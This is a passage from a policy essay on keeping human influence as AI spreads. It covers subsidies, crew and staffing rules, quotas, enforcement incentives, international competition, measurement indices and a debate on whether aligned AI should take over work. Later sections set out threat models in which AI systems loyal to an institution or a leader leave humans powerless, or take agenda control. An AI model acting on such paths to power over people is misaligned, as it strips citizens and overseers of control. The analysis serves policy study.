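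A government could instead protect the work that helps citizens understand and criticise how they are governed, such as law, education and research. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could write and interpret laws too complex for people to deal with unaided. They suggest requiring AI output in law, science and institutional processes to be understandable to humans. A country would need people well trained in these fields to judge whether it is, though perhaps not many. A few hundred lawyers could read every bill for a parliament, but they would have to come from a larger profession in which beginners still learned on routine cases.

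If the aim is employment, the key sectors are the large ones that AI threatens, perhaps call centres, shops and road haulage. Choosing these sectors is the most expensive option and probably does the least for human influence, because a million subsidised call-centre workers would have little power to stop a government from acting. It may also be the most popular, since these sectors employ the most voters.

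### What a wage subsidy would cost

Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year and AI can do it equally well for $10,000. An employer who cares only about cost would need a subsidy of $50,000 a year to keep the person, so keeping a million such jobs would cost $50 billion a year. A 10 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would pay for about 136,000 of these jobs.

If *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the AI, and *v* is how much more the AI's work is worth to the employer each year, the subsidy has to be:

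*w* − *c* + *v*

If the AI's cost falls to $1,000, the subsidy rises to $59,000, and as the cost approaches zero, the subsidy approaches the full $60,000 wage. If the AI's greater speed or accuracy is worth another $15,000 a year to the employer, the subsidy must be $65,000 when the AI costs $10,000 and $75,000 when it costs nothing. The subsidy exceeds the wage whenever this extra value, *v*, is greater than the AI's cost, *c*.

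At that point, the government could pay the person $60,000 to stay at home and still save money. Compared with giving someone the same income in cash, the subsidy costs an extra *v* − *c*. In the first example, the subsidy costs $10,000 less than cash because the employer contributes what it would have spent on AI. It costs $5,000 more with the better AI and $15,000 more with free AI. To justify the extra cost, a government would have to believe that it was buying something besides the person's income, such as influence over an institution or a reserve of skill. The extra cost is higher if the alternative is less generous. A government that would otherwise pay a basic income of $20,000 spends an extra $30,000 even in the first example.

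The $50 billion estimate also assumes that the government subsidises only the jobs that AI would otherwise take. The government would struggle to identify those jobs, and every employer would have a reason to claim it was about to automate. If three million people did this work and AI threatened only one million of them, subsidising everyone would cost $150 billion, or $150,000 for each job saved. Employers could also exaggerate how cheaply AI could do the work. The government might reduce both problems by holding an auction and paying the employers willing to keep people for the smallest subsidy.

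### Staffing rules and quotas

A minimum staffing rule sets how many people must be present, such as two on a train or one for every five patients on a ward. Keeping the person in the example still costs $50,000, but the employer and its customers pay, so a legislature can adopt the rule without raising taxes or finding the money again in each budget. The rule is hard to apply to work such as a ministry's policy advice, which has no clear unit, like a train or a patient, for setting the number of staff.

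A quota reserves a share of the work for people. For example, a law could require humans to teach half of a school's lessons or decide a third of a tribunal's cases. The share is hard to measure, because software has no working day to compare with a person's, and a tribunal that counted cases could give people the simplest third. Germany has a different kind of quota. Employers with at least 20 staff must fill 5 percent of jobs with severely disabled people or pay a levy, and many pay the levy.

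| Instrument | What the law fixes | Who pays | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | The payment for each job | Taxpayers | The payment has to rise |
| Staffing rule | The number of people on each train, crane or ward | The employer and its customers | The employer gains more from repeal |
| Quota | The human share of the work | The employer and its customers | The employer gains more from repeal |

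### Train crews, petrol stations and docks

American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, made two the minimum for most trains. Smaller railways can use one-person crews after notifying the agency if the trains carry no hazardous materials or the practice began at least two years before the rule. The largest railways, and any railway that wants to start moving hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval and must show that a single person would be "as safe or safer". The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one in August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

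The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The railways objected that this left out the largest cost, the wages they would have saved by removing the second person. The Eleventh Circuit called this speculation, since the railways could still apply to use one-person crews. The estimate excludes those wages, so it is poor evidence of what it costs to hold off automation. Most trains already had two people on board, and the rule costs more the more of those workers the railways would have removed.

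The rule also depends on the claim that a second crew member makes trains safer. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that no substantial data support the need for a second person, but the court accepted other evidence, including safety research and accounts of accidents that a second crew member had prevented. The FRA will let a railway use one person if it shows that its technology makes this as safe as using two. Like the Singapore principle for AI agents, the crew rule lets human involvement shrink as the technology improves.

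Political support for the crew rule has shifted. Under the first Trump administration, the FRA dropped an earlier proposal and tried to override state crew rules, but another court threw out its decision. The second Trump administration defended the 2024 rule in court, and BLET, a union of train drivers and other rail workers, publicly thanked the administration.

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has lasted much longer. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) traces it to large petrol stations that wanted to stop a small competitor from offering cheaper self-service. They cited safety and jobs, and the ban took effect in 1949. It now supports about 7,000 attendants, who earn around $16 an hour. The fine is $50 to $250 for a first offence and $500 for each later one. Attendants also enforce the ban by stopping drivers who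 reach for the pump.

Oregon had a similar ban. When it let drivers in rural counties pump their own fuel, prices there fell by about 4.4 cents a gallon, according to the economist Vitor Melo. In a brief based on Melo's research, the Cato Institute predicts a larger effect in New Jersey, where labour costs more. The Knee Regulatory Research Center is less sure, because it sees no clear change in Oregon's price data. If New Jersey's drivers buy about 4 billion gallons a year, an extra 4.4 cents a gallon costs them $176 million, or roughly $25,000 per attendant. Drivers get their tanks filled in return, and since a full-time attendant earns about $33,000, the ban may cost less than paying attendants their full wages not to work.

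Oregon repealed the rest of its ban on self-service petrol in 2023, but New Jersey has kept its ban. In a 2022 poll, 73 percent of New Jersey respondents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol (Michigan Public, 2022). In another poll, 70 percent said they would pump it themselves to save 15 cents a gallon. A repeal bill, the *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act* (LegiPlex, 2026), has been before the state senate since January 2026. It is unlikely to pass because the speaker of the lower house has said he will not allow a vote on repeal while he holds the post (Lakewood Alerts, *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*).

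American dockworkers won limits on automation through their union contract. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports on the East and Gulf Coasts for three days in October 2024. In early 2025, nearly 99 percent of voting members approved a contract for 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. It runs until 30 September 2030. Employers may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The previous contract also prohibited fully automated terminals, according to S&P Global (2023). The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) between the union and USMX, the employers' group, keeps earlier terms in force unless it changes them.

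FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes the other limits. The contract sets a baseline of one worker for each gantry crane that runs on rails or tyres, forbids remote control of the cranes that unload ships, and bars AI from clerical work. Employers need the union's agreement, or failing that an arbitrator's decision, to introduce new technology. The union put the cost of the whole contract at $35 billion, but that includes a 62 percent pay rise over six years, so the cost of the automation limits alone is unclear.

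The union can request audits, and an employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day. That is $3.65 million a year, roughly the cost of 24 workers at $150,000 each. A terminal that could replace 100 people would save far more than the penalty, so the threat of another strike is probably the stronger deterrent.

Partial automation has continued under these limits. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make some movements on their own, and employers can assign several cranes to one worker, who lifts and places containers by video. The union obtained one extra job for each such crane, but Labor Notes reports that in New Jersey the new workers will maintain the equipment rather than operate it. The contract keeps people employed at the port but gives them less direct control over the cargo.

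### Rulings and laws from 2026

Chinese courts have gone further than most in protecting workers from replacement by AI. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled for a man named Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models. When AI took over his job, the company offered him another at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets employers end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger. According to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the court held that replacing a worker with AI does not count as such a change. Fortune (2026) reported that the court also said companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

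These cases were about compensation, and neither ruling appears to have put a person back in the job. Zhou was contesting the size of a 311,695-yuan payoff. In a similar case in Guangzhou, the court awarded a graphic designer 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of 41,000 yuan in severance, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). A company that wants to automate can still pay compensation, or wait for people to leave and not replace them. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, also doubts that the Chinese state has the capacity or the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

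On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which covers dismissals that rely on software, along with other employment laws. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), employers must also disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. An employer can still replace a thousand people with AI if a human makes the decision and the company discloses the reason. The package also bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. This rule is much closer to a human-participation requirement than the layoff rules are, because it reserves a task for people in a field that citizens need to understand.

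### Whether a legal requirement gives workers leverage

People whom an institution keeps only because of a subsidy or a law may have no bargaining power.

Suppose 1,000 of the subsidised workers in the wage example strike for ten days, in a year of 250 working days. Their employer saves $2.4 million in wages, loses $2 million in subsidies, and spends $400,000 on AI to do the work, so the strike costs it nothing. Any subsidy that makes an employer indifferent between people and AI also makes it indifferent to a strike, at least if it can switch to AI at once. If the government paid $55,000 per job instead of $50,000, the strike would cost the employer $200,000. The workers would then have some leverage, but only because the government was paying more than it needed to preserve their jobs.

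Staffing rules are different, since an employer that cannot find the required people has to stop operating. The owner of a petrol station in Paramus, New Jersey, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that he had to close in the middle of the day for lack of attendants, although his customers could have worked the pumps. Similarly, if the law required two people on every train, a strike could halt the railway even if the trains could drive themselves. A staffing rule can therefore give workers leverage, as long as it stays in force during the strike and the employer cannot easily hire replacements. Under a quota, their leverage would also depend on the period over which the law measured the human share of the work. A school that had to meet its quota over a year could use AI during a two-week strike and schedule more human-taught lessons afterwards.

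But workers with this kind of leverage depend on the state to maintain it. In December 2022 the US Congress imposed a contract on rail unions to prevent a strike, because the trains could not run without the workers. If the trains drove themselves, Congress could instead suspend the rule requiring a crew for a month. Conductors might still win concessions from a railway, but only as long as legislators preferred tolerating the disruption to suspending the rule.

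Requirements for human participation are least secure in the army and the civil service, where human leverage matters most. The state both employs the people and writes the rule, so it can remove the requirement when they use their positions to resist. A constitutional requirement would be harder to remove, but it would still only work if the government obeyed the courts.

### Refusal, reserve skills and political support

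People an institution does not need can still have power over it if the law makes their decision final. Juries are the best example. Judges could try most cases without them, and probably faster, so jurors are necessary mainly because the law requires them. Yet an American jury's acquittal ends the case, and the state cannot punish jurors for it. But an institution can come to use such people less. In the United States, only about 2 percent of federal criminal defendants go to trial, and most of the others plead guilty.

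If a drone can do a soldier's job, the soldier's refusal to fire changes nothing unless the drone cannot fire without a key that the soldier holds. An official who only approves what AI has prepared is in a similarly weak position. Exposing abuses is easier than stopping them by refusal, because a whistleblower needs access to information but does not have to do essential work. A mandate for human participation could therefore achieve something even if it only kept people present, with the right to see the records and legal protection if they disclose a crime.

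The number of people employed also matters. A government that needs half a million soldiers has to recruit from much of the population, whereas one that keeps 500 to meet a legal requirement can choose the most loyal. A staffing rule for the security forces would have to cover recruitment as well as numbers, perhaps by selecting some members at random, as courts do with jurors.

Human participation can also preserve skills needed when AI fails. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely. Guaranteed jobs would give people a reason to keep training. The FRA identified eight safety functions that train conductors perform and the automatic collision-prevention system does not, and it was also concerned about outages in that system. The practical need for these skills gives workers leverage that does not come from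 a statute. But workers have to practice the specific skills they would need in an emergency. The dockworkers who maintain cranes in New Jersey may be unable to operate them in an emergency, so a rule meant to preserve that ability would have to require regular practice at the controls.

The best-supported reply is that workers defend rules that protect their jobs. The Federal Railroad Administration received around 13,500 comments on its train crew proposal, and more than 98.5 percent supported it. New Jersey's Assembly speaker refused to allow a vote on repealing the state's ban on self-service gas, saying repeal would cost "thousands and thousands of jobs." But gas station attendants make up fewer than one in a thousand of the state's residents, so the ban probably survives more because drivers like staying in their cars. A rule that keeps people in courts or ministries may not have similar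 public support.

Workers who defend their own jobs may not defend anyone else's influence. If officials decide each year which employers receive a subsidy, workers who depend on it have a reason to support whoever is in office, much as in an oil state. A staffing rule gives officials less of this power, because the employer pays the wages and the number of workers required does not depend on which party they support.

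## Evasion, competition between countries, and how long the limits could last

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol costs drivers a few cents a gallon, and few bother to oppose it. If a rule made a bank pay people for work that software could do at a hundredth of the price, the bank would have a reason to break the rule, lobby for its repeal or move the work abroad.

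### When breaking a rule pays

A firm that cares only about money gains by breaking a rule when:

*B* > *p* × *F*

Here *B* is the benefit of the breach, *p* is the chance that a regulator detects and punishes it, and *F* is the penalty. With a benefit of $50 million and a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the firm. If the regulator also confiscates the benefit from firms it catches, a penalty above $450 million is enough, because the firm then has only a 90 percent chance of keeping the $50 million.

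Better AI raises *B*, the benefit of breaking the limit, while the statute stays the same. If the benefit grew to $200 million and the regulator still caught 10 percent of breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter them. If the penalty stayed at $500 million, the regulator would have to catch more than 40 percent.

The formula probably overstates how many firms would cheat, because many obey rarely enforced laws out of habit, conscience or fear for their reputation. But a few cheats with much lower costs could take customers from the honest firms, which would then have to copy them or shrink. The formula also doesn't account for legal avoidance, such as buying finished work from a contractor to reduce an AI tax.

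For comparison, Chapter XII of the EU's AI Act caps fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine | With €2 billion turnover | With €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a prohibited purpose | 7% or €35 million | €140 million | €1.4 billion |
| Failing in a provider's or deployer's duties, including human oversight | 3% or €15 million | €60 million | €600 million |
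| Giving the authorities false or incomplete information | 1% or €7.5 million | €20 million | €200 million |

If the smaller company gained €50 million by skipping human oversight, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 83 percent. For the larger company, with the same gain, a chance of just over 8 percent would be enough. But larger companies usually gain more from automation. If proper oversight costs a company of any size 1.5 percent of its turnover, the 3 percent maximum fine deters it only if the regulator catches at least half of all breaches.

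The low fine for false information could also encourage forgery. If an inspector asked the smaller company for its review logs, handing over honest ones could cost it €60 million. Handing over forged ones could cost it €80 million if the authorities discovered the forgery and imposed both fines in full. The company would therefore expect to lose less by forging the logs if the chance of discovery was below 75 percent.

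Fast revenue growth weakens the fines further, because they are based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's annual revenue grew twelvefold, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a 3 percent fine would amount to 0.25 percent of its current revenue. Fines for companies that supply general-purpose models have the same weakness, because the European Commission's *Article 101* also caps them at 3 percent of the previous year's turnover or €15 million.

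Fines for small companies and start-ups are capped at the percentage of turnover or the fixed sum, whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 for an oversight failure. Each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities. That discretion is a serious gap in a law meant to preserve human influence over the state, although fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another.

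Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the fine, because a company with $100 million in assets cannot pay $500 million. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2026) let the EU's AI Office enter business premises, copy records, act on complaints and recover its enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules. But these powers mainly cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A retailer that screens job applicants with another company's software answers to a national authority, which may have far fewer inspectors.

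### Competition between countries

A country can enforce its limits perfectly and still lose influence to countries without them. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One limits AI and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other lets AI run its companies and ministries and grows by 10 percent. After 20 years, the second economy is about 3.7 times as large as the first and can support a proportionally larger military budget. The second country would have gained power relative to the first, but its people would have less say in how that power was used.

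Duvenaud argues that states granted freedom mainly because it made them stronger. If he is right, competition could favour governments that keep their citizens quiet once AI does the work and the fighting. He told 80,000 Hours that politicians would promise to keep humans in the loop, but competitive pressure would stop any party from doing so.

The danger depends on how much faster the second country would grow, which nobody knows. If it grew by 4 percent instead of 10, its economy would be only about a fifth larger than the first country's after 20 years. A country also doesn't have to be the strongest to stay independent, as many small democracies show.

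Some limits would barely slow growth. A country could ban AI systems from owning assets without falling behind, because no company needs them to. Requiring a person to approve every purchase would slow growth a great deal. Competition would therefore weaken the limits unevenly, starting with those that require people to take part in everyday decisions.

Governments also have a strong reason to exempt their armed forces, because falling behind is most dangerous there. The AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But soldiers and police are among the people whose refusal to cooperate matters most to a government, so these exemptions could remove some of the most valuable leverage people have over it.

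### Three international precedents

Countries have tried several ways to stop competition from undermining a costly rule. One is the global minimum corporate tax, which more than 130 countries endorsed in October 2021. It sets a minimum rate of 15 percent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, its home country can collect most or all of the missing €10 million. If neither country collects it, others where the group operates can. The low-tax country therefore gains little from undercutting other countries and has a reason to raise its own rate and keep the revenue.

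Most EU countries, Britain, Japan and South Korea began applying the tax in 2024. The United States did not adopt it, and members of Congress threatened to tax investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the most important cross-border rules, though countries can still top up the tax on profits earned at home. The tax has survived, but the exception is large because many of the most profitable multinationals, and most of the leading AI companies, are based in the United States.

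The EU's carbon border charge applies to imported goods, namely steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European steelmakers pay for their carbon emissions, so importers of foreign steel must pay a similar price, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This encourages other governments to price carbon themselves and keep the money, and Turkey passed a law for its own emissions trading system in 2025, partly for this reason. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization. The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but importers do not start buying certificates until February 2027, so its record is still short.

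A similar charge on AI would need a figure for how much human oversight went into a product, and nobody can measure that as engineers measure emissions. The EU assigns default emissions to goods when producers supply no reliable figures. A country could copy this by assuming that AI made all the decisions behind an imported service unless the seller proved otherwise. However, a loan assessment or a legal opinion can cross a border by email without passing through customs.

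The most direct method is to make access to a large market conditional on following its rules. The AI Act applies to providers that sell into the EU even if they have no office there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The GDPR has worked this way since 2018. Many foreign companies complied to keep their European customers, and Brazil and other countries passed similar laws. But companies can also withhold products from a market. Meta launched Threads in more than 100 countries in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December because of uncertainty about the rules.

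Market access gives a country leverage over what foreigners sell to it, but much less over how a foreign company makes decisions at home, and almost none over how a foreign government polices its citizens. The leverage also shrinks if the country's market becomes a smaller share of the world economy. If countries with half of the world economy adopted limits and grew by 3 percent a year while the rest grew by 10 percent, their share would fall to about 21 percent in 20 years.

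Even a market as large as the EU has found it hard to keep to its own timetable. Its July 2026 amendments postponed the rules on human oversight as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions against treating the amendments as a broad pause. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The EU therefore added bans that cost respectable companies little while delaying rules that would cost them more, as the warning by Kulveit and colleagues would suggest.

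### What countries would have to verify

Any agreement on AI limits also needs a way for each country to check that the others comply.

| Limit | What a partner country would have to verify | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | That reviewers have time to think and that their refusals stand | Caseloads, records of refusals and tests with planted errors |
| Autonomy limits | Which steps the AI takes without a person | System logs and permissions, which a software update can change overnight |
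| Ban on AI ownership | That a living person can take control of the assets | Ownership registers and test transfers |
| Market limits | How much each principal's agents commit in total | Payment companies' records |
| AI taxes | That companies pay the agreed rate on the agreed base | Tax returns and audited accounts |
| Human participation | That people do the work and could do it without AI | Payrolls and practical exercises |

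Taxes are the easiest measure to verify because companies already keep audited accounts and tax authorities already exchange information. An international agreement would probably start with taxes, although they do the least to preserve human influence. Human oversight is harder to verify because the evidence is in confidential files. Few governments would let foreign inspectors plant errors in benefit claims to test whether reviewers catch them, and even fewer would allow this in police work.

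### Measuring the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. A legislature could use them to decide when to tighten a limit, and countries could use them to compare their positions without inspecting each other's files. Some of the indicators are much easier to collect than others.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | Whether they could start now |
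|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National statistics offices | No, because accounts do not separate AI's contribution |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Statistics offices, through business surveys | Partly, once they define a major decision |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Banks, card companies and payment services | Partly, if they label agents' payments |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Statistics offices and tax authorities | Yes, with a rough classification of industries |
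| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Online platforms | Partly, because detection is unreliable |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Survey companies | Yes |
| Complexity of legislation | Parliamentary libraries | Yes, from length and cross-references |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | National auditors | Partly, since security forces keep much of it secret |
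| Whether democratic processes still affect outcomes | Political scientists | Only through expert judgement |

The share of corporate decisions made by AI is probably the most useful of the economic indicators. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. It could start by also asking who chose the company's last three large suppliers and whether anyone rejected the software's first suggestion. Managers might exaggerate their own role, so the bureau would need to check some replies against company records.

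Measuring how much people use AI can give a misleading picture of how much control they have. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who writes all their code with AI may have either more control over the result than before or less. It suggests interviewing users and checking whether they can predict what a system will do, because someone who can operate a powerful system but doesn't know what its controls do is not very powerful.

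Conversations with AI are another source of data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including Douglas and Duvenaud, looked for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models. The paper distinguishes a person's disempowerment in a particular situation from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and built into institutions. The two could be connected if people working with AI produced work that served human values less well but outcompeted work by people alone. Conversation data cannot show whether that work displaced anyone else's, so it would have to be combined with data on companies.

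Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a more formal method in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the American research organisation RAND. They count "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. There are ten possible groups of three, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, the committee still meets a rule requiring a human majority, but only one of the ten groups is entirely human. Unless all three people agree, any majority needs an AI system's vote.

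The count would also miss an AI system that had no vote but chose which options reached the committee. Moon and Boudreaux list this kind of agenda control as one of three ways people lose influence, along with removing people from decisions and giving AI systems a vote. They recommend minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. These minimums would be hard to apply to a ministry, because its organisation chart may not show whose agreement actually decides an issue.

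Moon and Boudreaux found no widely accepted measure of how far human decision-making has eroded. The Gradual Disempowerment Index, which Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours in August 2025, was meant to help fill this gap, but nobody appears to have published it. In July 2026 Metaculus, Turan's forecasting platform, listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030, and threats to American democracy. The first is the closest to the index Duvenaud described, but it covers how quickly society will adopt AI, and it is hard to tell empowering uses from disempowering ones.

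Metaculus has made more progress on jobs. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss its forecasts of a possible fall in total employment by 2035 and more pressure on entry-level workers. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small independent website, gathers existing figures on AI in the economy and culture. For political influence, the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* offers a method to copy. Political scientists chose 39 indicators in six areas, such as electoral integrity and civil liberties, and forecasters predict how each will change. A similar panel could choose indicators of human influence, but its members would first have to agree on what they were measuring.

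A published index could also do harm if governments started manipulating the figures. A ministry told to reduce the share of decisions made by AI could have an official sign each one so that it counted as human. Douglas raises this problem and also warns that governments may come to benefit from reducing human influence. It would therefore be safer for universities or foreign institutes to collect some of the data.

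### What a stopgap has to buy time for

In May 2025 Douglas called red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term". He added that this approach depends on finding barriers that are clear, useful and feasible. His view is reasonable, since most of the limits become more expensive to keep as AI improves, though the delay they provide is valuable only if people use that time.

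Kulveit and colleagues want people to use the time the limits provide to work on the democratic reforms, AI delegates and system-wide alignment research they recommend alongside the limits, and to develop better forecasting and bargaining tools. Douglas hopes AI will make new forms of government possible, for example through mediators that can prove they are neutral, or ways to reveal one relevant fact without disclosing anything else.

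Duvenaud and several colleagues, including Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, are training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They can then test how well a model predicts the headlines of 1940. If the method works on the past, a model trained on recent text could forecast the effects of a particular policy. Duvenaud thinks politicians would find it easier to agree on a costly limit if they all trusted the same neutral forecast. The project is small, and the researchers keep finding information from after the cutoff date in the training text.

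A commenter on Douglas's post argued that making people more productive with AI might postpone full automation slightly, but AI companies would still have most of the control. Douglas replied that extending the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is worthwhile because that period is especially good for useful work. His reply is stronger if governments and researchers use the time to design better institutions, such as parliaments, because keeping people in jobs like approving insurance claims would do little to advance that work.

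Legislatures may also have a deadline for passing the limits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must adopt taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The same reasoning applies more strongly to rules that keep people in the army or the civil service, because those rules restrict the government itself.

### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

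Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions could reach a point where they can no longer take decision-making back from AI. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. For example, a flood agency might keep moving its planners to emergency relief and let AI allocate the money because people are too slow. The planners leave or forget their skills, so the agency delegates more. Eventually, to take decisions back, it would have to rebuild its expertise from nothing, when AI would be cheaper and another flood would always be more urgent.

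Sahoo also warns that formal rights to challenge AI decisions can make matters worse, because people who see that a complaints process exists may accept more delegation, even if almost no complaint succeeds. This is a good reason to publish how many challenges succeed as well as how many people make them.

The core of the paper is a simple equation for an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends. If *C* is that capacity and *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, then each year:

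next year's *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates half its decisions but keeps its staff practiced loses 4 percent of its capacity a year and still has about 54 percent after 15 years. One that delegates everything and lets its staff's skills go unused loses 17 percent a year and has about 6 percent left after the same period. In Sahoo's main scenario, in which delegation grows over time, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. With other rates of decline, it takes 8 to 50 years.

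These figures are weak evidence about real governments. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall while an institution delegates anything. Sahoo considers the point of no return a robust result because it appears in all three scenarios, but all three use the same equation. The rates of decline come partly from studies of individual memory and outsourced factory work, which may be a poor guide to how a ministry loses capacity.

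Sahoo's only historical case, the US federal budget, doesn't test the effect of delegating decisions to AI. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and from about 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than 6 percent of that. Sahoo acknowledges that the case covers only one country and that the parameters are uncertain.

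The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits the older finding that operators lose skills when machines do their work. It also suggests how to design a stopgap. Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for long-term planning and reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would be faster, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. In his model, procedures for contesting decisions delay the point of no return from about 18 years to 25, and protected budgets delay it to 38. The exact numbers mean little, but the ranking makes sense because people can't make much use of a right to object unless they know enough to object.

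Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. An agency could spend one week a year deciding a sample of its cases without AI, and publish how long this took and how many decisions outside reviewers found to be wrong. If the results got worse two years running, the law could stop the agency from delegating more work to AI until it had trained enough people. The test would be expensive for an agency with 200,000 cases a month, but even a few hundred cases would show whether its staff still knew how to do the work. The tests would need to start soon, while the agency could still hire people who had done the job without AI.

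## The objection that aligned AI should be allowed to take over the work

An agency that keeps its staff in practice at deciding cases without AI accepts slower and perhaps worse decisions. Davidson thinks this would be a mistake if the AI were well aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls people selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Aligned AI could make better decisions and might even increase people's effective control, much as someone with a good accountant has more control over their money than someone who guesses at their own tax return.

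He complains that many of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest would stop AI from replacing people even after strong evidence that it was deeply aligned. Without such evidence, he would want any company run by AI systems to have a human owner. He therefore accepts at least one limit for now and disagrees mostly about when limits should end.

### Whether the scenario needs misaligned AI

Davidson finds gradual disempowerment convincing only if AI is misaligned or if power ends up with a small group of people. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries. If they had truthful, superintelligent assistants, the assistants would tell them they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who cheated.

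He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is one-tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the chance of those other outcomes were 20 percent, the chance of this one would be about 2 percent, which is enough to justify a limit with minor drawbacks but perhaps not one with major drawbacks.

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks people could still lose their influence. He would agree with Davidson only if "aligned" meant something much more ambitious, such as AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

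Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution itself, as its nominal leaders often do. A government's AI could be loyal to the state in general, and then officials would rubber-stamp its proposals and no human would have real power. Or it could be loyal to a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

Davidson asked why officials would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not protect the state's people, since that is one of the state's formal purposes. Both are good questions, and Kulveit's second possibility is a version of the concentrated power that Davidson already fears. But neither point does much to weaken the case for limits, because a citizen whom the state no longer needs is in danger whether an AI or a president controls the army.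 A rule that kept many people in the army could help in both cases, while a ban on AI ownership would help only if an AI were in control.

Another co-author argued that leaders might knowingly give up control. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleased afterwards. Each such deal would pressure rivals, who need power now to have any later. Aligned AI might also perform so much worse than other AI that companies would not use it, even if they knew how to build it.

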